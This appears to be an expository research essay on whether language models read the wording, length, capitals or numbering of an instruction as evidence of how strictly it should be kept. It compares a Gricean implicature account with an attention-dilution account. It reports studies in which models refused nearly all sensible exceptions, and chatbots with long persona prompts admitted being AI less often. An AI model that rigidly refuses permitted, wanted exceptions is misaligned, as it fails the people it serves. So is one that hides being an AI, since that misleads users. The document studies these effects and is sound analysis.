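# Whether language models read the form of an instruction as evidence of what is wanted

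## What counts as the form of an instruction, and what it could tell a model

Large language models produce text, and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer, in response to written instructions. Researchers who measure how reliably models follow instructions have repeatedly found that the wording or layout of a requirement changes how closely a model keeps to it, even when the requirement itself stays the same. They have not settled why. The model may be using the wording as evidence of what the writer wants, or some wordings may be easier to follow.

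Take a museum that runs a chat assistant for visitors and wants short replies. It could write the requirement in at least four ways:

- as a plain sentence: "Keep replies under 100 words."
- as a long-winded sentence: "When you are writing a reply to a visitor, please make sure that the total length of the reply comes to fewer than 100 words."
- as a numbered rule: "Rule 4: Keep replies under 100 words."
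- as a rule in capitals: "Replies MUST be UNDER 100 WORDS."

A program that counts words would pass and fail exactly the same replies under all four.

Suppose the museum hires an assistant to answer visitors' emails and hands over one of the four versions. All four set the same 100-word limit, but each would give the assistant a different picture of the manager. The plain sentence looks like an ordinary working rule. A careful assistant would follow it, but would probably write 120 words to a visitor who needed the step-free route explained. The long-winded version might make the assistant wonder why the extra words are there. Perhaps "total length" is there because somebody once left the greeting out of the count, or perhaps the manager is just wordy. "Rule 4" implies that there are at least three other rules and that someone thought about them as a set. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*,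 a guide to writing instructions for the company's Claude models, recommends numbered or bulleted steps "when the order or completeness of steps matters", so a reader who knows that advice could infer that nothing on the list is optional. The capitals suggest that something has gone wrong before, and that it would be wise to ask before making an exception.

Developers themselves use the comparison with a new employee. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, gives the case of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee would guess at a sensible reason (the airline does not want to seem to be forecasting delays) and act accordingly, and Anthropic wants Claude to do the same. This is Anthropic's aim, and the example does not show how far its models behave that way.

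### Content, form and matched instructions

A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions a model should act on, such as a developer or a user. Here the museum and the visitor are both principals. The museum's rule would normally be in the *system prompt*, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the conversation. OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution, the *Model Spec* (2025), calls these instructions "developer messages" and keeps "system" for messages that OpenAI adds itself.

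The *content* of an instruction is what the model must do or avoid doing to satisfy it. The *form* is how the instruction expresses that content, including its wording, length, numbering, layout, tone and emphasis. *Matched instructions* have the same content but different forms. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) test models with matched instructions in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They hold the task, the target, the checking program and the model's settings fixed and change only the wording, for example from "Answer using exactly eight words" to "Do not use more or fewer than eight words".

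A shared checking program, or *verifier*, is a good but incomplete test of matching. The same word counter could check both "Try to keep replies under 100 words" and the museum's rule, yet a model could satisfy the first with an honest attempt that came out at 110 words. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) use a fuller test in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, a study of models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether it broke a written safety policy. Before they count two versions of a policy as equivalent, three annotators compare the versions on six points: how binding the rule is, which cases it covers, which exceptions it allows, where the burden of proof lies, which verdict holds by default, and how serious a breach has to be. Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" passes, but replacing it with "should avoid" fails because it weakens the rule and so changes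 its content.

By that test the museum's capitals are form, because "keep" is already an order and MUST adds no obligation. A model may still treat the two wordings differently. The judges that Weng and colleagues tested responded to content. Swapping a strict policy for a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction. But rewrites that the annotators had certified as equivalent also flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the flips that came from rerunning the identical prompt. Those four judges were small, cheap models. A frontier-scale judge showed no such excess, so the size of the problem depends a good deal on the model.

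### How a model comes to follow instructions

Developers build these models in two broad stages. In the first, they train a network to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, most of it written by people. That text is full of requests and what came after them, in safety notices, exam papers, and emails from managers with the replies underneath. If people answer orders in capitals more promptly than orders in ordinary type, a network that has learned to predict their answers has learned that connection too. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, suggest something similar when they describe models' responsiveness to urgency and authority as "social calibration absorbed from human-generated text". Direct evidence about this stage is more limited. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, put the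 answer-bearing words of a text in capitals and found that models gave those words more attention, meaning more weight relative to the rest of the text in the model's internal processing. They trace the effect to the first stage, but every model they list had already gone through the second, so their experiments cannot show which stage produced it.

In the second stage developers train the network on conversations and reward the responses they want. People, other models or a program may judge the responses. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used programs. They took an ordinary request, appended one or more constraints such as a sentence limit, had the model write 16 responses, ran a short program over each, and shifted the model towards the responses that passed. *VerIF* (2025) uses a reasoning model to check softer requirements. This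 kind of training rewards a model for meeting constraints only as the training set phrases them, and Zhan and colleagues point out that benchmarks commonly express each constraint through a single fixed template. A model could therefore learn to follow a constraint more strictly when its wording is familiar. Pyatkin and colleagues show that the learning can be narrow. Some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on the 25 constraint templates of the standard benchmark, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models of the time, scored below 50% on 58 new constraints. But the new constraints asked for new things instead of rewording old ones, so the gap makes attachment to a phrasing plausible without showing it. Ratings could have a similar effect, because if raters penalise a broken rule more harshly when it was written in capitals, the model will learn to treat capitals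 differently.

### What strictness consists of

*Strictness* is how closely a model keeps to an instruction. The usual measure is the *compliance rate*, the share of responses that satisfy the instruction. For a given wording $f$, Zhan and colleagues compute it as

$$\bar{C}_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|\,I\,J}\sum_{m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{ijmf}$$

where $C_{ijmf}$ is 1 if the verifier passes the $j$-th response of model $m$ to task $i$, and 0 otherwise. $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of models, $I$ the number of tasks and $J$ the number of responses to each task. Subtracting the rate for one wording from the rate for another gives the effect of the change.

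A model can have a high rate of following instructions because it never makes an exception. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked people and models to imagine buying flour for a friend's birthday cake. The price was one cent over the friend's limit, and 92.3% of people bought the flour anyway. In another scenario, a shop accepted returns only of shirts in original condition, but a customer's shirt had arrived torn; 72.7% of people processed the return. Models from four developers, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, refused in nearly all such cases. A model that refuses to buy the flour gets a perfect score for following the friend's instruction, even though the friend needs the flour for the cake.

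*Over-application* is the different fault of applying an instruction to cases it was not meant to cover. For example, Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may use a tool too often when a prompt from an earlier generation tells them "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool". An exception, by contrast, is a case that does fall under the instruction, but in which the principal would not want it followed.

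Geng and colleagues test whether form matters by giving a model two contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work raises productivity and to argue that it lowers it. They use conflicts because they observe that models follow a single easy instruction almost every time, which leaves no room to see an effect of form. Before one of the two instructions they put a *framing prefix*, a short phrase such as "This is urgent" that adds social context and leaves the task unchanged, and they record which instruction the model follows. When the two instructions come from different principals, developers intend something other than tone to decide which one the model follows. OpenAI, for example, ranks instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's.

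These measures can change independently. Suppose the museum meant its limit to apply to chat replies but not to letters the assistant drafts for visitors. Suppose it would also want the assistant to break the limit when a visitor with a severe allergy asks what is in the café's lunches. The museum tests three of its four versions on the same conversations. The figures are invented.

| What the museum counts | Plain | Long-winded | Capitals |
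|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions answered in under 100 words (of 100) | 96 | 85 | 96 |
| Allergy questions answered in full, over the limit (of 20) | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Draft letters wrongly held to under 100 words (of 20) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Visitors' requests for 300 words where the limit won (of 20) | 12 | 12 | 19 |

The capitals look harmless on ordinary questions, where the compliance rate is the same as for the plain sentence, but they make the allergy answers and the letters worse. The long-winded sentence lowers compliance but does no other harm.

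### Three things form might do

Form might change how a model interprets the principal's request. The phrase "total length" could lead it to count the greeting. Anthropic gives a programming example in which a user who writes "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" may get suggestions when they wanted the model to make the changes. Models do go beyond the literal words to some extent. In experiments reported in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), models' judgments about whether someone had broken a rule followed both the rule's text and its purpose, but also shifted with the wording of the system prompt.

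The same request might seem more or less important depending on how it is presented. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judge models were more lenient about a rule when they saw it in a full set of 57 than when they saw it alone. Depending on the model, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules showed a statistically significant change in verdicts. A person given 57 rules might conclude that they cannot all be vital, and the models may have inferred something similar. But they may also have checked each rule less well because there were so many, and the leniency alone does not show which happened.

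The remaining possibility is that form only makes an instruction easier or harder to process. Alternating capitals, as in "wRoNg", illustrate this fairly cleanly, because it is hard to see what a writer could mean by them. In one model that Dillitzer and colleagues tested, alternating case drew more attention to the answer-bearing words than full capitals did, but accuracy fell. Their explanation is that the odd spelling makes the meaning harder to extract. Text-only reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were almost unaffected.

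A model treats form as evidence about the principal if the form changes its reading of the request or of the request's importance, but not if it merely has trouble parsing a clumsy sentence. The two cases can look identical from outside. Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" both required exactly N words, and all five agreed that they did. Models complied with the second 12.2 percentage points less often. The agreement suggests that the two sentences ask for the same thing, at least to a human reader. But Zhan and colleagues did not ask the five how much the limit seemed to matter, and the second sentence is also harder to parse.

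The museum has a practical reason to care which it is. If its staff write in capitals out of habit, and the model takes capitals to mean "no exceptions", then the museum has unknowingly told its assistant to withhold ingredients from people with allergies. A principal who does not know which features of an instruction the model responds to cannot tell what it has asked for. Similarly, Geng and colleagues argue that responsiveness to social cues need not be a flaw, but becomes a problem when it works as "an uncharacterized influence". A model that reads only the literal words would not be the answer either. OpenAI wants its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction, and Askell and colleagues want requests read "neither too literally nor too liberally".

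There are two competing explanations for why the form of an instruction changes a model's behaviour. According to the *implicature account*, the model infers from the form what the principal wants, while in the *attention-dilution account*, the form alters the share of the model's attention that an instruction gets.

To choose between the two accounts, we first need to work out what each one predicts. The next step is to measure how models respond to matched instructions that differ in wording and length, then in layout, then in tone and emphasis, because a difference that disappears under careful measurement needs no explanation. After that come experiments for which the two accounts predict different results. The advice to give people who write instructions and the design of a *form-invariant* model, one that behaves the same under matched instructions, both depend on how those experiments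 come out.

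## The first explanation: form signals what the writer means

The implicature account takes its main idea from the study of human conversation. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice asked how people convey things without saying them. In one of his examples, somebody asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener will wonder why the speaker mentioned prison, and may conclude that the friend is the sort of person who would be tempted to steal, though the speaker never said so. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an *implicature*.

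Grice thought that listeners can work out implicatures because they assume that speakers are trying to cooperate. According to his *cooperative principle*, speakers should contribute whatever the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided the more specific maxims under this principle into four groups, which Davies (2000) lists. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say what is true and supported by evidence (quality), be relevant (relation), and express themselves clearly, unambiguously, in good order and without "unnecessary prolixity" (manner). The *maxim of manner* matters most here because matched instructions differ only in how they are expressed.

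### Unusual wording, unusual meaning

Linguists often illustrate the maxim of manner with the sentences "Black Bart killed the sheriff" and "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) uses the same pair. Both sentences are true if Bart shot the sheriff, but someone who hears the second will probably imagine something more roundabout, such as Bart tampering with the sheriff's gun. "Killed" is shorter and is what people normally say about an ordinary killing, so a speaker who avoids it presumably has a reason.

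The linguist Laurence Horn described this pattern in 1984 as a *division of pragmatic labour*. Short, ordinary expressions go with typical situations, and longer or rarer expressions go with atypical ones. Stephen Levinson later called the idea the *M-principle*, or M-heuristic. Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, quote his version of it: "what is said in an abnormal way isn't normal". An inference of this kind is called a *manner implicature*.

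People do choose between short and long forms in roughly this way. Butnaru and colleagues cite experiments in which Phillip Wolff asked people to choose descriptions of events. When something came between cause and effect, such as a breeze that blew a door open after Sara opened a window, people chose the long form ("caused the door to open") about 85% of the time and the short form ("opened the door") about 5% of the time. When Sara pushed the door herself, they chose the short form 58% of the time and the long form 38%.

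Tsvilodub and colleagues break the listener's reasoning into steps. The listener considers how a speaker would normally describe each possible situation, rules out any situation whose normal description is simpler than what the speaker said, and picks the most likely of those that remain. In the museum example, a manager who wanted an ordinary word limit would have written "Keep replies under 100 words", which is simpler than the long-winded sentence the assistant received. The assistant therefore rules out an ordinary limit and must find something unusual for the manager to have meant, such as a limit that includes the greeting.

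A speaker can also *cancel* an implicature, for example with the words "I do not mean to imply", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* explains. "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die; in fact he shot him" is odd but consistent. "Black Bart killed the sheriff, but the sheriff survived" is a contradiction, because "killed" entails that the sheriff died. Likewise, the museum could write "Replies MUST be UNDER 100 WORDS" and add that it puts all its rules in capitals. The limit would still apply, but the capitals would no longer suggest that it was especially important.

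### The inference as a calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the reasoning exact. Let "strict" mean that the principal wants a rule kept without exceptions. Then

$$P(\text{strict} \mid \text{form}, \text{content}) \propto P(\text{form} \mid \text{strict}, \text{content}) \times P(\text{strict} \mid \text{content})$$

The last term is how likely the reader would think the rule is to be strict, judging by its content alone. The term before it is how likely a writer would be to use this form for a strict rule. The reader works out the same product for a rule that is not strict and compares the two. Matched instructions have the same content, so if a reader treats them differently, the difference has to come from the reader's beliefs about when writers use each form.

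Suppose a writer uses MUST in 80% of hard rules (those that allow no exceptions) and 20% of soft ones, and half of all rules are hard. Hard rules with MUST make up 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the total, and soft rules with MUST make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A rule with MUST is therefore hard with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Now suppose an editor capitalises every rule before anyone sees it. MUST is then equally common in hard and soft rules, so a rule with MUST is hard with probability 0.5, the same as any other rule.

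On the same numbers, if there is no editor, a rule without MUST has only a 0.2 probability of being hard, so by emphasising some rules the writer makes the others look optional. A reader can also often detect the editor. This writer uses MUST in half of all rules, so ten rules in a row would all have it by chance only about once in a thousand times. If a reader initially thought an editor was as likely as not, seeing MUST in all ten rules should make them almost certain that there is one. The probability that any given rule is hard then drops back to about 0.5.

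Wolff's percentages can go into the formula too. If direct and indirect events are equally common, someone who hears "Sara caused the door to open" should put the probability that the event was indirect at 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.38), or about 0.69. For "Sara opened the door", the probability that the event was direct is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.05), or about 0.92. The unusual form is fairly weak evidence here because people also use it for ordinary events.

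The *rational speech act* framework is a more general model, which tries to derive speakers' habits from their goals instead of taking them as given. *On the Same Wavelength* (2025) sets out a simple version. With a term added for the cost of an utterance, it has three parts:

$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](s)\,P(s)$$

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - c(u)]\big)$$

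$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Here $s$ is a situation and $u$ an utterance. $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if the utterance is true of the situation and 0 if not, $c(u)$ is a penalty on the utterance, such as its length, and $\alpha$ is how reliably the speaker picks the best option. $L_0$ is a literal listener, who knows only what words mean and how common each situation is. $S_1$ is a speaker who wants that listener to guess the right situation while keeping $c(u)$ low. $L_1$ is a listener who reasons about the speaker, again using Bayes' rule.

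This basic model cannot explain the sheriff example. Both sentences are true whether the killing was direct or roundabout, so the literal listener makes the same guess after either. The speaker can then choose between them only by length, and "caused the sheriff to die" is longer by the same number of words whatever Bart did. The speaker therefore uses it equally rarely for both kinds of killing, and the listener can't infer from it which kind happened. The same is true of matched instructions, because they also have the same literal meaning.

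Modellers have had to add assumptions to derive manner implicatures. One that Tsvilodub and colleagues mention is that the listener is unsure exactly what each expression means. If either sentence might have a narrower meaning than the dictionary gives it, speakers do best to use the sentence that takes less effort for the common event and the one that takes more effort for the rare event. The MUST example adds a different assumption, that writers capitalise rules they worry about and worry more about hard rules. For emphasis and tone, at least, the implicature account depends heavily on such facts about writers, which a model can learn only from seeing how people write.

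### What the account predicts about instructions

It is easy to think of reasons why each feature of form would make a careful reader stricter, and nearly as easy to think of reasons why it would not.

| Form | Reason to be stricter | Reason not to be |
|---|---|---|
| Long wording | The writer took trouble over this rule | The writer was unsure, and left room for judgement |
| A number in a list | The writer checked the rules as a set and wants all of them kept | Rule 4 may matter less than rules 1 to 3 |
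| Polite tone | The writer is asking for something important | The reader can decline a request |
| Capitals or MUST | The writer saves them for hard rules | The writer uses them everywhere |

Length is the hardest feature of form to interpret. Cong (2024), in *Manner implicatures in large language models*, repeats Horn's example "I was not unaware of the problem", a long way of saying "I was aware of the problem". A listener can take it to mean that the speaker was "damn well aware" or only slightly aware. The extra words suggest that the ordinary meaning is wrong, but not whether the intended meaning is stronger or weaker. Similarly, a manager who writes three sentences about a word limit may care about it a great deal or may be hedging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this indeterminacy among the known problems of Gricean theories, along with clashing principles and predicted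 implicatures that nobody draws.

Questions such as "Could you close the door?" are such a common way to make polite requests that a reader may attribute the extra words to courtesy and infer nothing about the rule. Framing prefixes such as "This is urgent" are less ambiguous because they state a reason explicitly.

The implicature account can fit almost any single result. It can explain why a model follows long instructions more strictly, if length signals importance, or less strictly, if length signals doubt. To avoid this, a researcher has to predict the direction of the effect beforehand. By Bayes' rule, a form is evidence that a rule is strict if it is more common among strict rules than among rules that allow exceptions. To measure this, one could collect real system prompts, ask their writers which rules allow exceptions, and count how often each kind of rule is long, numbered, polite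 or in capitals.

The account makes firmer predictions about when an effect should grow or shrink. Capitals should matter more when one rule in ten uses them than when all ten do, and less if the reader knows that the writer always uses capitals. Length should matter less in a prompt where every rule is long.

### Whether models draw such inferences

Early language models mostly missed implied meanings. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on short exchanges. In one, Juan answers an invitation to a party with "I have to work", and the model is correct if it gives a higher probability to "which means no" than to "which means yes". Models that had only learned to predict text scored around 60% or less, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 scored about 82%, and people averaged 86%. All the models that did well had been trained further on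 instructions written for individual examples, so this further training seems to matter a good deal.

Juan's answer is an implicature of relevance. Implicatures of manner proved harder for models. Cong built 96 pairs of sentences such as "The intruders killed the victims" and "The intruders caused the victims to die". A model passed a pair if it gave "killed directly" the higher probability after the short sentence and "killed indirectly" the higher probability after the long one. Guessing would pass 25% of pairs, but none of the seven models passed more than 15%. Most of them favored the same reading after both sentences. *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner* (Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg, 2024) reports a related failure. When a remark contains needless information, people infer that something unusual is going on. The models did not draw this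 inference, apparently because they did not react to the redundancy at all. If that were still true of current models, it would be hard to argue that they infer anything from the wordiness of an instruction.

The models in those two studies are old, and Cong's were also small. Tsvilodub and colleagues also used an old model, GPT-3.5 from 2023, on 15 short stories that ended in a sentence of the "killed" or "caused to die" type. When asked directly, it nearly always chose the typical event, even after the unusual sentence. They also tested it with a program that made it carry out the steps of the inference separately. It had to propose alternative wordings, compare their complexity and judge which event was likelier. With the program, it reached the expected reading about 80% of the time. The model could apparently do much of the inference, but didn't combine the steps without help.

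Butnaru and colleagues ran the main recent test of manner. They wrote 188 items, each pairing a sentence such as "The chef caused the butter to melt" with a statement that the chef did it either in a normal, direct way or in an unusual or indirect one. The model had to decide whether the sentence entailed the statement, contradicted it, or was neutral. Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, answered "neutral" every time and scored 0%. When prompted to reason step by step and consider what a speaker would imply by that phrasing, it scored 21.8%. When the prompt stated the M-heuristic and illustrated it with "Larry caused the car to stop", it scored 100%.

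Both the 0% and the 100% should be interpreted carefully. "Neutral" is correct if the question is about logic, and a model could reasonably read it that way. Butnaru and colleagues also took the right answers from linguistic theory rather than human judges, and some of those answers seem too strict. For example, the expected answer is "contradiction" when the chef "caused the butter to melt" in a normal way, but Wolff's participants chose that kind of sentence for 38% of direct events. The 100% shows that the model can apply the heuristic when the prompt includes the rule and a worked example, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

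The format of the question may also have lowered the score. *VakyArth* (2026), which tested five models in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, found a persistent gap between scores on multiple-choice questions and scores on entailment questions like those of Butnaru and colleagues. When the models erred, they tended to choose the literal reading instead of guessing at random.

Newer models do better on other kinds of implicature, though their scores can overstate their ability. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested models up to GPT-5.4 on 271 items. On short invented dialogues, the best model recognised 81% of the implicatures, compared with 91% for people. On excerpts from real telephone conversations, the best model recognised 60%, compared with 78% for people. The simplest items used the word "some",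 which usually implies "not all", and several models matched or came close to the perfect human score on these. But two of the models scored 100% even when the researchers removed the sentence containing "some", so they must have been relying on what is generally true rather than interpreting what a speaker meant.

In other tests, help with the reasoning mainly benefits weaker models. In *DRInQ* (2026), prompting models to work through the question, the context and the speaker's intention raised gpt-5-nano from 41% to 73% and gpt-5-mini from 71% to 81%, but did little for larger models. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave models a summary of Grice's theory and raised accuracy by up to 9.6 percentage points. *On the Same Wavelength* used a game in which players guess a point on a scale, such as hot to cold, from a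 clue such as "early winter". Large models guessed almost as accurately as people, and adding an explicit rational speech act calculation did not significantly improve their guesses. They may already do something equivalent, although the game tests the choice of a clue rather than the form of a sentence.

More reasoning does not always mean more implicature, however. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each model fixed and varied only how long it could think before answering. Longer thinking made 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally. In GPT-5, the "not all" reading of "some" became 20.6 percentage points less common. They also interrupted Qwen3-8B's reasoning to track the change. It gave the "not all" reading in 35.8% of cases with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, and 1.1% by the end. But thinking made the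 same model better at implicatures that depend on context, and raised its accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points.

The pattern also varies between models. In DeepSeek-V4, thinking made the "not all" reading more common. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking made it more or less common depending on whether the answer was yes-or-no or a choice of three. Training also matters. In the OLMo-3 family, the "not all" reading fell from 75.6% to 39.7% after training on examples of reasoning. A test of whether form carries meaning for a model should therefore record how long the model thought. The effect on instructions is hard to predict. Capitals might lose their force if the model reasons that they add nothing to the literal rule, or gain force if its reasoning considers why they are there.

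### Answering a question and acting on the answer

Nearly all these tests ask a model what somebody meant, but the museum needs to know what its assistant will do, and a model's answer may not match its behavior. Asked about a word limit in capitals, a model might say that the writer sounds very strict, then send the next visitor a 120-word reply that is over the limit. Another model might have no view when asked but keep closer to the limit.

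Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, come closest to measuring the step from recognising an intention to acting on it. They first tested how well models could identify the intention behind indirect messages, such as "I don't know how to start this assignment", which implies a request for guidance. Larger models agreed more closely with people. Hota and Jokinen then had models reply to such messages, with and without a prompt that stated the implied intention. People rated the replies as more relevant and of higher quality when the prompt stated it. A model that always recognised the intention and acted on it should have gained little from being told. But the prompt also contained other guidance that may itself have improved the replies, and Hota and Jokinen do not treat the gain as a pure measure of how well the models grasp implicature.

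A good score on a pragmatics test shows that a model could be reading form as evidence, and a poor score makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Stronger support would come from asking the same model how strict the writer of each instruction seems and, in a separate conversation, having it carry the instruction out. If the model inferred strictness from form, it should comply more strictly with the wordings it judged stricter.

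### The objection that a model only reproduces patterns

A more basic objection to the implicature account is that Grice was describing people who have intentions and attribute intentions to each other, whereas a language model predicts text. On this view, the model has no concept of a speaker, and if it follows rules in capitals more strictly, that is only because compliance tends to follow capitals in its training data. Gvoždiak (2025) argues similarly in *Pragmatics beyond humans* that theories in Grice's tradition rely on assumptions about humans that fit predictive systems poorly, and prefers probabilistic models such as the rational speech act framework.

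The same paper also describes a view that supports a reply. Reto Gubelmann holds that the norms people follow in using language leave traces in text, and that models can in principle learn from them. If writers save MUST for hard rules and readers respond accordingly, a network that learns this pattern has learned the result of the readers' inference.

In the MUST example, suppose people never make exceptions to hard rules, and make them to soft rules in half the cases where an exception would be sensible. A reader who uses Bayes' rule will make exceptions to rules with MUST in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of those cases, and to rules without it in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. A network that has only learned how often exceptions follow each kind of wording will make them at the same rates. It doesn't need a concept of a writer to do this, and for ordinary rules no test of its behaviour could distinguish it from the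 reader who has one.

If somebody told both the reader and the network that an editor had capitalised every rule, the reader would go back to a probability of 0.5 that the rule is hard, and would make exceptions in 25% of cases. A network that had learned only the link between MUST and compliance would stay at 10%. A network that had also learned how people treat house style might move to 25% too, and for the museum's purposes it would then be making the same inference as the reader, whether or not it understands intentions. Cancellation is therefore a useful experiment, but a model that stayed at 10% might still have drawn the inference and failed to withdraw it. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that models often failed to revise an implied belief even after the speaker had explicitly denied it.

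## The second explanation: form changes how much attention an instruction gets

On the attention-dilution account, form can change a model's behaviour without the model inferring anything about the writer. The model has a limited amount of attention to divide among everything in a prompt, and wording that draws more of it to an instruction makes the model more likely to follow that instruction. The museum's capitals would then work much as a bigger sign does, by drawing more attention to the instruction.

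### How a model divides its attention

Attention is a step in a model's arithmetic. A model writes one token at a time, and before each one it combines information from the text so far. It does this with *attention heads*, of which a large model has hundreds or thousands. Each head computes a score for every token before the current point, and the score is high if the token holds the kind of information that the head has learned to pick out. The head then turns the scores into weights with a formula called *softmax*:

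$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $a_i$ is its weight, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The head outputs an average of the tokens' information, weighted by $a_i$. The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

Suppose an instruction has $m$ tokens, and each scores $d$ higher than each of the $n$ neutral tokens around it. The instruction's total share of the head's attention is then

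$$A = \frac{m e^{d}}{m e^{d} + n}$$

If a 10-token instruction has $d = 3$, each of its tokens gets $e^3$, or about 20, times as much attention as a neutral token. The whole instruction then gets as much attention as 200 neutral tokens, so among 1,000 neutral tokens it gets 200/1,200 of the total, or about 17%.

| Text around the instruction | Instruction's share |
|---|---|
| 1,000 neutral tokens | 17% |
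| 1,100 neutral tokens | 15% |
| 1,000 neutral tokens and ten rival instructions of the same size and score | 6% |
| 10,000 neutral tokens | 2% |

The second and third rows each add 100 tokens to the first. The figure for the instruction falls by about one percentage point when the added tokens are neutral text, and by more than ten when they are rival instructions.

Training might, however, teach a model to offset this dilution. The share depends on the ratio of $m e^d$ to $n$, so a model could make up for ten times as much neutral text by scoring the instruction about 2.3 points higher (the natural logarithm of 10).

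This sketch describes one head at one moment. In a real model, some heads may attend almost entirely to an instruction while others ignore it, and the scores change with every token the model writes. Early layers can also copy an instruction's general meaning to later tokens, so the model can follow it without attending to the original words. Behaviour also doesn't have to change in proportion to attention. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured how much attention small models gave to a sentence they needed. One model performed almost normally until the sentence's share fell to about 35%, then got worse quickly.

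### What the account predicts about form

The predicted effect of longer wording depends on what the extra words are. If an instruction grows from 10 tokens to 20 and the new tokens score as highly as the old ones, its share in the sketch rises from 17% to 29%. If the new tokens are padding that scores no higher than neutral text, the original ten tokens' share falls from 16.7% to 16.6%. Like the implicature account, this one can accommodate an effect in either direction, but it implies that pure padding should do little harm.

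A longer instruction can also take attention from other instructions. If a prompt contains two 10-token instructions among 1,000 neutral tokens, each instruction might get 14.3% of the attention. If one is doubled in length with high-scoring tokens, it gets 25.1% and the other falls to 12.5%. A test that checks only the reworded instruction would miss this drop. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports a possible example of this effect. Chatbots with 200-word instructions admitted to being AI less often than chatbots with short ones. The difference was greatest when the instructions described a character to play, even if they did not mention questions about identity. The long description may have weakened the chatbots' tendency to disclose that they were AI by taking up more attention. But it also specified the character more fully, so the content changed along with the length, and the study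 did not measure attention.

Emphasis should help an instruction if it raises the instruction's attention scores, and Dillitzer and colleagues found that capitals drew attention to a word. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 neutral tokens and ten instructions, each with 6.7% of the attention, and that capitals add 0.5 to a token's score. One instruction in capitals would get 10.6% and the other nine 6.4% each. If all ten were in capitals, each would get 7.7%. The attention account therefore predicts that emphasis works best when it is rare. The implicature account predicts the same, so finding this pattern would not help to choose between them.

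The difference is clearer if the museum adds a note saying that it puts all its rules in capitals, which cancels what the capitals implied. In the sketch, the note only adds a dozen tokens and changes almost nothing.

If this explanation is right, tone should have little effect. "Please" is one token and contains no information about word limits. "This is urgent" should have no more effect than an equally long prefix such as "This is Tuesday", unless the model has learned to give more weight to text that follows a claim of urgency.

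Numbering also adds only a few tokens, though the numbers might help an attention head find where one rule stops and the next begins. The number of rules actually in the prompt should matter, not the number implied by a label such as "Rule 4".

### Whether length hurts by itself

The claim that long prompts dilute instructions can mean that extra text weakens an instruction whatever the text says, that competing instructions weaken it, or that a bad position in the prompt does. Ordinary prompts combine these possible causes. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that compliance generally falls as instructions get longer or contain more constraints. Longer instructions usually contain more constraints, so this trend doesn't show whether length or the number of constraints is responsible.

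*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that a longer input is enough to hurt performance. The researchers gave five models problems in mathematics, question answering and coding, and lengthened the input with irrelevant text. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed. It still fell when the extra text was only whitespace, and when the researchers masked the extra tokens so that the models could not attend to them. The masking result is hard to reconcile with the attention-dilution account, because masked tokens have a weight of zero and take no attention from other tokens, so any harm they do must have another cause.

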